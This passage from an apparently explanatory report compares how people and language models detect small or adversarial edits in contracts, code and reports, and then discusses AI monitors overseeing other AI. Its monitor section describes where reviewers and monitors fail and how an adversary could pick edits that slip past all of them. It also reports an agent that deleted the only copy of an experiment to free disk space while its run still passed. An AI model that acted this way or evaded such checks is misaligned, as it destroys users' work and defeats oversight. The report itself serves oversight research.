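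Half of the readers were medical students, and the median reader spent only 20 minutes on the paper. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time did only slightly better; they found 11.5%. When Cole and colleagues asked the readers afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, and many had been thinking about the study's conclusions instead.

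Adding more readers helps less than the average detection rate suggests. If each reader had an independent 4.7% chance of noticing each discrepancy, the chance that all 260 would miss a particular one would be 0.953²⁶⁰, or about 1 in 270,000. Yet none noticed that the paper implied a patient had a score of −24.8 on a scale with no negative values, and 82% of readers missed even the most conspicuous discrepancy. Some errors are hard for nearly everyone to notice. FIND also showed this with seven models, which all missed the same 78 errors.

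No model reviewed the heart study in this experiment. Many of the discrepancies can be found with arithmetic alone, so a current model would probably do much better than the median reader, who found none, but it might not do better than the best reader, who found 26.

### Contracts, finance and code

The FIND, CLAUSE and ContractScrub scores above are for models only, so they don't show whether an analyst or a lawyer would find more errors in the same documents. In SUMMEDITS, people given the same information as GPT-4 scored a few points higher on both financial and legal text. But they had a short summary to check against its source, which is far easier than searching a bond disclosure. The lawyers in *Better Call GPT* worked from a playbook, so their results don't show whether they would notice a change to a term the playbook leaves out.

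Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and on average they found between two and three. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so human reviewers, like models, face a tradeoff between recall and false alarms. More experienced developers were not reliably better. The code was unfamiliar to all of them, though, and a programmer who maintains a project might catch much more.

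### Change blindness

People can miss surprisingly large changes in what they see, which psychologists call change blindness. The term may also seem to fit a model that misses an edit.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered version of it. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 80 milliseconds, and the cycle continued until the viewer identified the change. Viewers took an average of 10.9 seconds to identify changes to things of marginal interest, such as the height of a railing in the background, and 4.7 seconds for objects of central interest. Without the blank screens, they took about one second.

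The blanks matter because a change normally produces a brief signal of motion, which draws the eye to it. A blank screen makes the whole picture flicker and hides that signal. The viewer then has to check objects one at a time, remembering each through the blank and comparing it with what appears next.

*Failure to Detect Changes to People During a Real-World Interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998) showed that change blindness can happen outside the laboratory. An experimenter stopped pedestrians on a university campus to ask for directions. During the conversation, two men carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different experimenter took the first one's place behind it. Only 7 of 15 pedestrians noticed that they were talking to someone else. In a second version, the experimenters dressed as construction workers, and 4 of 12 pedestrians noticed.

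The usual explanation for change blindness is that people retain few details of a scene once it is out of sight. A model with a reference copy doesn't have that problem, because both versions stay in its context window. Claude Sonnet 4 found nearly all the missing lines in a poem of several hundred lines, which it should not have been able to do if memory were the obstacle. Fu and colleagues' explanation for missed deletions, that a gap contains nothing to attend to, also has little to do with memory.

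But some psychologists argue that people often retain both views and fail to compare them. If they are right, the parallel is closer, because a model can also have two passages available and never compare them. This probably happens with many of the missed errors in FIND.

A diff shows a programmer where to look, much as the motion signal does for a viewer. In the flicker experiment, Rensink and colleagues also found that viewers identified changes faster when they first saw a word naming the part of the picture that would change. A needle test gives a model the same kind of help, because the question names what to find.

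Memory could become a problem for a model once the earlier version is no longer in its context. In a long editing session, for instance, software may replace the oldest text with a summary to make room. The model would then have to compare the current contract with a summary of the old one, and could have no evidence of a change to a detail the summary left out.

The analogy with change blindness doesn't apply to a reviewer who has no reference copy. Change blindness is a failure to notice a difference between two views, and this reviewer has seen only one. If an edit raised the liability cap in a contract, for example, the reviewer would have no original figure to compare it with.

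### Missing what is in plain sight

Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on something else. Unlike change blindness, it doesn't require anything to change. In the best-known medical example, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) had 24 radiologists look for small growths in five lung scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

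In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tried a similar test with text. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 (75%) noticed it. For the other 46, it was a normal finding from an eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones, and only 10 (22%) noticed it.

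An adversarial edit would be more like the eye examination, because it would look like it belonged in the document. However, the physicians' task was to report abnormalities, so some may have noticed the normal eye examination and seen no reason to mention it. Kates and colleagues also asked members of their own team to look for the inserted text, and those members found it easily.

This matches what happened when researchers changed the task they gave models. When Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 to review a paper with a false claim, it praised the paper, but when they asked it to check the claim, it identified the claim as false. A more detailed prompt tripled Gemini's recall on astrophysics papers. In both cases, the model could find errors that it had missed while doing a different task.

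It is harder to tell whether a model failed to notice an error or only failed to mention it than it is with a human reviewer. Researchers can ask a radiologist afterwards what they noticed, and the radiologist has to answer from memory because the scan is gone. A model asked the same question still has the document in its context, so it can search again with a better idea of what to look for. A correct answer then shows that the model can find the error, but not that it noticed it the first time.

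Finding one problem can also lead people to miss others. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes this in radiologists, who may become less likely to notice further abnormalities in an image after finding one. Models could have a similar weakness, but FIND can't test this directly because each document has only one planted error.

### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson (1981), who discovered the effect, had people read the question aloud, so they didn't miss the error by skipping the name. But the wrong name has to fit the context, and people who miss the error with "Moses" easily notice it when the name is "Nixon".

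The Moses illusion seems closer to a missed edit than change blindness does. The reader can see the whole sentence and knows the correct version, but substitutes a plausible reading for the actual words. One explanation is that people check words against memory only roughly, and Moses is similar enough to Noah to go unnoticed.

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) wrote 50 new questions of this kind, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3 accepted the false assumption in 72% of them, although separate questions showed that it had the necessary knowledge in every case. Warning it to check for untrue assumptions reduced the share to 32%. ChatGPT accepted the false assumption in 16% of the questions and GPT-4 in 8%, so newer models were already less prone to this error in 2023.

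*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result for ChatGPT. The researchers used trivia questions from an earlier study of people and told the model to say "wrong" if it detected an error. One question asks in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, where "cat" should be "dog". ChatGPT flagged only 13% of the questions when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one, and 17% when it was more distant, such as "mouse". Vicuna, a small open model, flagged about 2% in both cases.

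The choice of questions could explain much of this disagreement. A whale has no gills, so any answer that says where they are is false. But the Snoopy question has a correct and helpful answer, *Peanuts*, whether or not the model notices the cat. Many models are trained to be helpful and may answer such a question even when they are told to object. A model reviewing a contract has a similar choice when it finds an odd word that doesn't affect the question it was asked.

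People are more likely to miss a wrong word when it is closer in meaning to the right one, which is the main evidence that they match words only roughly. The evidence for this effect in models is weak. ChatGPT's rates of missing close and distant wrong words differed by 4 points, and the difference was no longer significant when Cai and colleagues left out questions that had appeared as examples in published papers.

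There is better evidence that what a model has learned can override what it reads. According to *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), an experiment by Monea and colleagues found that GPT-4 ignored false passages and gave the answer it had learned 99% of the time. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that models that answer "two" are matching the question to a learned pattern about a biblical figure, animals and an ark. This fits well with Ismailov and Asanova's finding that models given altered programming problems often solved the familiar version instead.

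These are all older models. Current ones would probably catch nearly all of the original trick questions, which have been in print for decades, but they could still make the same mistake with less famous material. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that two years later, models still had trouble with questions that take false claims for granted.

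The Moses illusion is therefore the better parallel for some edits, especially a wrong word in a standard clause, a well-known formula or a common sorting routine. The model has learned the correct version of such passages and could read that version in place of the altered one. The same knowledge could also help the model catch the edit if it carefully compares each word with the version it learned.

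But the illusion depends on the reader knowing the right answer. No reviewer has learned the free cash of one Massachusetts town for fiscal year 2023, so a reviewer that accepts $32,813,163 has read the number correctly rather than confused it with a familiar one. It has no reason to doubt the number until it compares the sentence with the table. A liability cap raised consistently from $1 million to $10 million resembles the illusion even less, because neither the contract nor the reader's memory gives the right amount.

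### Replacing words in a model's own reply

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests whether models notice tampering with their own text as they write it. A model gets an easy question, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever it writes "the", software replaces the word with an unrelated one, such as "scarf", and the model has to continue from the altered text. The prompt does not mention the replacements.

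The experiment used 100 questions and 101 replacements, including the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. That made 10,100 trials for each of 19 open-weight models. Three language models judged each reply. They recorded whether it remarked on the odd word, whether it still gave the right answer, and whether it derailed, meaning it became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the odd word. A stricter label was for replies that stated that one word had replaced another. A reply could get several labels.

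| Model | Flagged the word | Gave the right answer | Derailed | Reported a substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 48% | 76% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 38% | 83% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 32% | 82% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 12% | 97% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 47% | 66% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 48% | 62% | 0.0% |

Across all 19 models, 1% to 46% of replies flagged the odd word, and 62% to 97% derailed. Bigger models were not clearly better at flagging. Fewer than one reply in a thousand reported a substitution. Replies that commented on the odd word usually gave a made-up, harmless explanation, such as a typo in the user's question or, from Gemma 3 27B, an attempt to be playful.

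Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln *p* for a token the model gave probability *p*, so less expected tokens have higher surprisal. Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap rose in every model, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the model gave its own next tokens only about 58% of their usual probability (e⁻⁰·⁵⁴), on geometric average. The largest rise was in gpt-oss-20B, which flagged only 13% of the swaps, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of 0.18 and flagged 46%.

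So tampering can affect a model's predictions without the model commenting on it. This doesn't show that the model detected the tampering and didn't report it, because nonsense in the middle of a sentence makes the next words harder to predict whether or not anything in the model represents it as an error.

The experiment provides little evidence about how well models review other people's documents. Nobody asked these models to look for errors, and they had a different task to finish. The software also kept replacing their words as they wrote, including in any comments about the problem. This may explain why so many replies derailed and so few described the substitution. Models that reason at length could also reach the 256-token limit before giving an answer.

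The study tested none of the strongest models, because every model had to fit on a single graphics card. Other studies have altered a model's written reasoning and then asked the model directly whether anyone had tampered with it. Cetoli describes the detection rates in those studies as modest, and warns that models tend to answer "yes" to such questions anyway.

The edits were also very different from adversarial ones. Repeatedly replacing "the" with "scarf" produces nonsense, so a reviewer looking for errors would probably find it at once. A higher liability cap is plausible and might not raise a model's surprisal at all, because many contracts have a cap of $10 million.

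## What raises the detection rate

Exact comparison with a trusted copy takes the least effort of any safeguard against small edits, and when such a copy exists, no language model can do better. It reveals even a change made consistently throughout a document, such as a raised liability cap in a contract.

### Trusted copies and hashes

Someone who only needs to know whether a file has changed can use a cryptographic hash instead of a full comparison. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, while changing one character almost certainly produces a completely different one. The function is also designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same string. Someone who records the hash of a contract on the day of signing can recalculate it years later to check whether the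 file has changed.

A changed hash doesn't show what was edited or whether the edit matters, and resaving a PDF can change its hash without changing a word. The recorded hash also has to be stored where an adversary can't replace it, because comparing hashes won't expose an edit by someone who can replace both the file and its recorded hash.

Both methods show only whether a document matches an earlier version, so they miss an edit that was already in the trusted copy. They can't be used on a new report, which has no earlier version. For a heavily revised contract, the comparison might list 400 legitimate changes and one adversarial edit. Someone would have to judge all 401 differences, though that is still much less to search than the whole contract.

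Comparing a document before and after a model edits it works well for checking the edits if the permitted changes are easy to specify. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code replaced company and product names in a long document and later inserted labels, and ordinary programs checked that it had changed nothing else. This kind of check would catch the unintended damage that models did to documents in DELEGATE-52, at least for tasks this simple.

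### Splitting the document

A reviewer with no trusted copy to compare against has to search the document for edits, and a shorter text is easier to search. The system for checking police policies found more of the known problems when it read fewer provisions at a time. But splitting a document can separate conflicting passages. With ten equal parts, only about one in ten of all pairs of statements are in the same part. Conflicting passages are often close together, so splitting probably separates fewer than nine in ten of them.

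The model could instead read every pair of parts together. A 100,000-token document split into ten parts has 45 pairs, and each part appears in nine of them, so the model would have to read 900,000 tokens.

Xie and colleagues' system, VeriSpec, groups passages by subject instead. They tested it on the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and looked for rules that no response could satisfy together. Under one rule, the model should leave alone any part of a user's text it wasn't asked to change. Under another, in a different section, code should normally run without syntax errors. If a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply only with code, the model has to break one of the rules.

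VeriSpec works in four steps:

1. A model divides the document into 405 rules and attaches the examples and exceptions that help to interpret each one.
2. The system groups the rules by topic and level of authority. Rules from different levels stay apart because the document already says which level takes precedence. After small groups merge, there are 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
3. Claude Opus 5 checks each group. To report a conflict, it has to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the examples and exceptions don't resolve the problem.
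4. The system repeats the check five times, and two people review the results.

The 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, of which 27,589 are at the same level of authority. The 32 groups contain at most 10,400 pairs, so the model has far fewer comparisons to make.

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with simpler methods, all using Claude Opus 5 and five attempts:

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Precision | Cost |
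|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Whole document, coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| Original text, split by section | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, split by section | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Related rules, no evidence required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

When given the whole document, the model often noticed an apparent conflict between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. When the researchers split the document by section, the model found a conflict only if both rules were in the same section. Grouping related rules uncovered more conflicts, but most of the 221 candidates were false alarms. The researchers reduced the false alarms by making the model justify each report.

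The numbers are small, and the researchers judged their own system's reports. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains. VeriSpec also cost about 11 times as much as the single prompt, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. VeriSpec can still miss a conflict between rules in different groups.

### Repeated passes and second opinions

Repetition probably mattered a lot for VeriSpec. The five passes produced 17 reports, which the researchers merged into 13 distinct candidates, so at least nine candidates must have appeared only once. Xie and colleagues say the total leveled off at the fifth pass, but that was also the last one. Because so many candidates appeared only once, a sixth pass might well have found more.

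A second model can also catch errors that the first one missed. If two reviewers each find 64% of the errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.36 × 0.36, or 13%, of the errors, so together they would find 87%.

The FIND results show how far this can be from reality. The seven closed-source models had recalls of 39%, 51%, 64%, 19%, 53%, 43% and 61%. If their misses were independent, the share of errors that all seven missed would be

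0.61 × 0.49 × 0.36 × 0.81 × 0.47 × 0.57 × 0.39 ≈ 0.009,

or about three of the 375 documents. The actual number was 78 (21%), and differences in difficulty between the sources explain little of that.

Most of the gap must come from errors that are hard for every model. Suppose that 20% of errors are too hard for any reviewer to find, and that each reviewer has an independent 80% chance of finding any of the rest. On average, one reviewer then finds 64% of all errors, two find 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²), or 77%, and three find 79%. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the total above 80%.

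The reviewers' results in this example are far from independent, even though the reviewers don't influence each other or share any unusual bias. The first extra reviewer helps, but the rest add almost nothing. An adversary who chose one of the hardest 20% of edits would get past every reviewer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is

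joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the rate for independent reviewers, and the second is what the correlation adds.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. With one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the same correlations held for document reviewers, a first reviewer with 64% recall would benefit from a second one as follows:

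| Second reviewer | Correlation | Recall together |
|---|---|---|
| 64% recall, independent | 0 | 87% |
| 64% recall, different family | 0.26 | 81% |
| 64% recall, same family | 0.36 | 79% |
| 51% recall, different family | 0.26 | 76% |

Choosing a second reviewer from a different model family helps a little, but that reviewer's own recall can matter more. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same for false claims. With one way of reading the models, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Judging a single claim is very different from searching a long report, so the correlations between reviewers could be higher or lower.

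*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Adding a different kind of check may therefore help more than adding another language model. A program can check the sums in every table, even long ones, and static analysis tools and targeted prompts have exposed errors that an ordinary model review missed.

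These calculations count an error as found if any reviewer reports it. Requiring a majority to agree would remove many false alarms, but it would also miss every error that only one reviewer reported. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

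A vote also contains less information than the number of voters suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits the statistician Leslie Kish with a standard formula for the effective number of independent estimates, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between them. With nine judges, a correlation of about 0.44 reduces the effective number to two.

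Voting is often unnecessary in document review, because a person can check a reported contradiction by reading the two passages. It makes more sense when there are too many reports to check this way.

### The cost of longer lists

Pooling reports from several models can catch more errors, but it can also produce very long lists. In FIND, GPT-5 listed about 3 problems per document, and the seven closed-source models together listed about 20, including duplicates. Using all seven raised recall from 64% to 79%. Over 100 documents, a reader would get about 1,700 extra reports for 15 more planted errors, or more than 110 for each one. The wasted effort would be smaller than this ratio suggests, because software could merge many of the duplicates and some of the other reports would describe real errors that nobody planted.

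Even so, the extra work may be worthwhile for an important document. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in a long financial report takes four hours on average. A person could check 20 reports in an hour at three minutes each.

At five minutes each, the 221 candidates in the VeriSpec comparison would take more than 18 hours to check and yield three real conflicts, while VeriSpec's own 13 candidates would take about an hour and yield five. Requiring evidence before a model reports a problem can therefore save people far more time than the extra computation takes. But a strict requirement could also discard a real error that the model can't explain well, so the requirement needs testing on planted edits too.

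### People and models together

The best evidence that models can help people find more errors comes from Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches for claims that may contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia and shows each one to a person with the relevant evidence. Experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than without it in the same amount of time.

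The 64.7% improvement is relative, so it doesn't show how many inconsistencies the editors still missed. Finding 16.5% of them instead of 10% would be a 64.7% improvement, and so would finding 82% instead of 50%. The inconsistencies were also ordinary mistakes that nobody had chosen to evade the editors or the model.

Semnani and colleagues also tested fully automated systems, the best of which had an AUROC of 75.1%. AUROC is the chance that a system gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen inconsistent claim than to a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would give 50%. A system at this level can usefully rank claims by suspicion, but it can't reliably decide which ones are wrong.

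That makes it reasonable to have the model search and a person judge what it finds. The person may also know things that aren't in the text, such as what the parties to a contract agreed. But the person has to check passages the model didn't list, too. In the study, 87.5% of the editors said they felt more confident with CLAIRE, which could be a problem if that confidence extends to passages the system never flagged, especially in a document with an adversarial edit.

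### Replacing reading with proof

For some software, a mathematical proof can replace the search for errors. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input, including those a fuzz test doesn't try.

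EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs about 239 test programs and that the core of a program called Rocq checked them. The proofs show that each test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more proofs than anyone could read. Nobody needs to read them, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that a model can therefore write nonsense while looking for a proof without doing any harm.

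Suppose someone changes one character in a library and makes a memory error possible in one of the test programs. The claim that the program never has such an error is now false, so no valid proof of it should exist, however inconspicuous the change. A failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that the code is wrong, because the proof may be hard to find. But a model can also try to prove the claim false. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* explains that success gives a concrete example of the failure.

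The guarantee covers only the property in the proof. A program can exit normally every time and still send a payment to the wrong account. Claude's proofs also assume a single thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory, and particular models of the processor and operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people still have to trust those models, the definitions in the proof, and the checker. Proving facts about the compiled program at least avoids having to trust the compiler.

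Other proofs rely on more assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined a set of proofs for a system called SP1 and listed their assumptions, including that an official processor specification was translated correctly and that some lookup tables are correct. The checker accepts these assumptions without proof, so a mistake in one could go unnoticed.

A proof can also establish the wrong statement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a model that had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the condition is never met, the formal statement counts as true, and a checker would accept a proof of it.

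Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but they also cite independent results. In one study, the software accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning. In another, language models judging whether specifications were correct missed a quarter of the failures. Checking that a formal statement means what its author intended is a form of document review, with the same risk of missing a small error.

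Telling a model which rules the code should satisfy can help it find bugs, even without a formal proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of Claude on logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, often without crashing. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for 21 bugs that developers had already fixed. Claude found 11 with ordinary code review and 8 with informal proofs, in which it tries to argue that the code is correct and treats each failure as a possible bug. When it was also given the rules that the code was supposed to satisfy, it found all 21 with informal proofs.

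A developer may see a smaller improvement than the increase from 8 to 21, because someone looking for an unknown bug might not think to write down the rule it breaks.

Most contracts and reports can't be proved correct in this way. Xie and colleagues kept the Model Spec in ordinary language because translation into formal logic tends to lose distinctions, such as between "may" and "should". Even for code, someone has to review the statement of what the proof establishes. That statement may be much shorter than the program, but small edits to it still matter. If someone changed the limit in Claude's proofs from 64 megabytes to 64 kilobytes, the proofs could still pass without covering many ordinary files. A reviewer might miss the change, but comparing the statement with the approved version would reveal it.

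## What this means for using AI to oversee AI

AI models now write far more than people can check, so developers use other models to help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that might be better than us at most of the skills a task requires.

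Some proposed oversight methods have two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that others break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise. In practice, much of the work of oversight involves reading long material, such as code, research reports, and records of an agent's thoughts, actions and results. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps.

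Checking the final result is not enough. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run counted as a success because the project passed its test, and only someone who read the record of the run would have noticed the loss.

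### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so a bug that the raters missed could be rewarded. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code. They tested it on bugs that people had planted:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and describes each one as if they had caught it in a review.
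2. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
3. CriticGPT, ChatGPT and other contractors each write a critique of the altered code.
4. Contractors compare the critiques without knowing who wrote them, and rate whether each one mentions the planted bug.

The second step makes these bugs more like adversarial edits than most planted errors are. Both models still caught substantially more of them than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

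The advantage was smaller for bugs that ChatGPT itself had made and a person had already caught. For these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques from teams, in which a person edited CriticGPT's draft, to critiques from an unassisted person 60% of the time. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

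McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another contractor read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave only 6% of the "flawless" answers such a low rating. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. About three quarters of the flags did not lead to a much lower rating.

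The answers in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) averaged only 300 to 400 tokens, well under a page. The paper acknowledges that they were short, and adds that it studied errors that can be pointed out in one place, not errors spread across an answer. Critiques also didn't significantly help contractors tell correct from incorrect solutions to hard competition problems.

OpenAI's later reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), handles much longer material. The model can search a whole code base and run programs. By October 2025 it was reviewing every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. The people who submitted the code changed it in response to 52.7% of the model's comments.

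That figure is closer to precision than to recall, and Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They also measured recall on known bugs, and the reviewer found a larger share in code written by people than in code written by OpenAI's own coding model. But an earlier reviewing model had found all of these bugs, so the test excluded any that both models would miss.

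*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's reviewer looks like a counterexample, unless "scalable oversight protocols" refers only to more elaborate methods such as debate.

### When records get longer

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested models as monitors, which decide whether another model's output is safe to release. In the main task, a customer asks an online assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to that customer or has leaked from someone else's account. Xu drew both customers' details at random from the same list, so a monitor that sees only the conversation can do no better than chance. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only a contract can do no better than chance at detecting that someone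 has raised the liability cap everywhere it appears.

To make the task solvable, Xu ran each request again with a different customer's data in the system. Xu gave the monitor both records and told it to block the reply if the detail differed between them and approve it otherwise. Models averaged 90.0% on short conversations, where guessing would give 50%.

Xu then lengthened the records from 2 turns to 64 by adding unrelated work before and after the detail. Five of the seven models did about as well as before or better. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended up barely better than chance, which their near-perfect scores on short records did not predict.

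None of the seven models was among the strongest of 2026, and a simple program could have compared the two details. But the monitors that failed had been told exactly what to compare, and a reviewer of a real record often isn't.

Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on real records of agent runs with up to 200 steps. People had marked the agent's first mistake in these records. The best model identified the step with that mistake in 26.8% of the software engineering runs and 32.3% of the computer use runs. Accuracy fell as the records got longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but each either flagged too many good runs or passed too many bad ones.

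The drop with length was steeper in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Seven models looked for the step that had caused a failure. They found it in 41.5% to 52.5% of customer service records, which averaged 29 steps, and in 7% to 17% of coding records, which averaged 120. The tasks were different, though, and naming the exact step is harder when there are four times as many to choose from. People also agreed less about the coding records.

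Other results on length are mixed. The method introduced in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step in 45.8% of records with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of longer ones from the same benchmark. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026), using a small model, found no clear relationship with length in one of its two datasets. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a Gemini model without reasoning did much worse on the longest records, but with reasoning it held up fairly well. As in Xu's experiment, the effect of length seems to depend heavily on the model.

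### Errors in long reasoning

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in 1,236 pieces of reasoning averaging about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo did best at finding the faulty sections, with a recall of 57% and a precision of 37%. Models did worse on longer reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own reasoning than on other models' reasoning.

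Newer models are much better at this. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for competition mathematics problems. GPT-5 judged individual steps with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, and scored 70.6% when it had to identify the first mistake or report that there was none. Weaker models accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the incorrect ones.

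Letting a model reason for longer improved its results, but taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick attempts barely helped. Missing steps may remain especially hard to detect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested reasoning about images, both people and models had the most trouble detecting omissions.

These were all ordinary mistakes, so the results do not show how well a reviewer would do against a model that was trying to hide something.

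### When tampering is rare

Most alarms are false when tampering is rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 contracts. The table below assumes the same 5% false alarm rate, but uses 10,000 documents, 10 of them tampered with, and GPT-5.5's 76% recall on FIND.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Clean | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| All | 507.1 | 9,492.9 | 10,000 |

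The reviewer catches about 8 tampered documents and raises about 500 false alarms, so 1.5% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, someone would spend 42 hours checking them, or more than five hours for each tampered document found.

That may still be worthwhile. Trębacz and colleagues suggest judging a report by its expected benefit, which is

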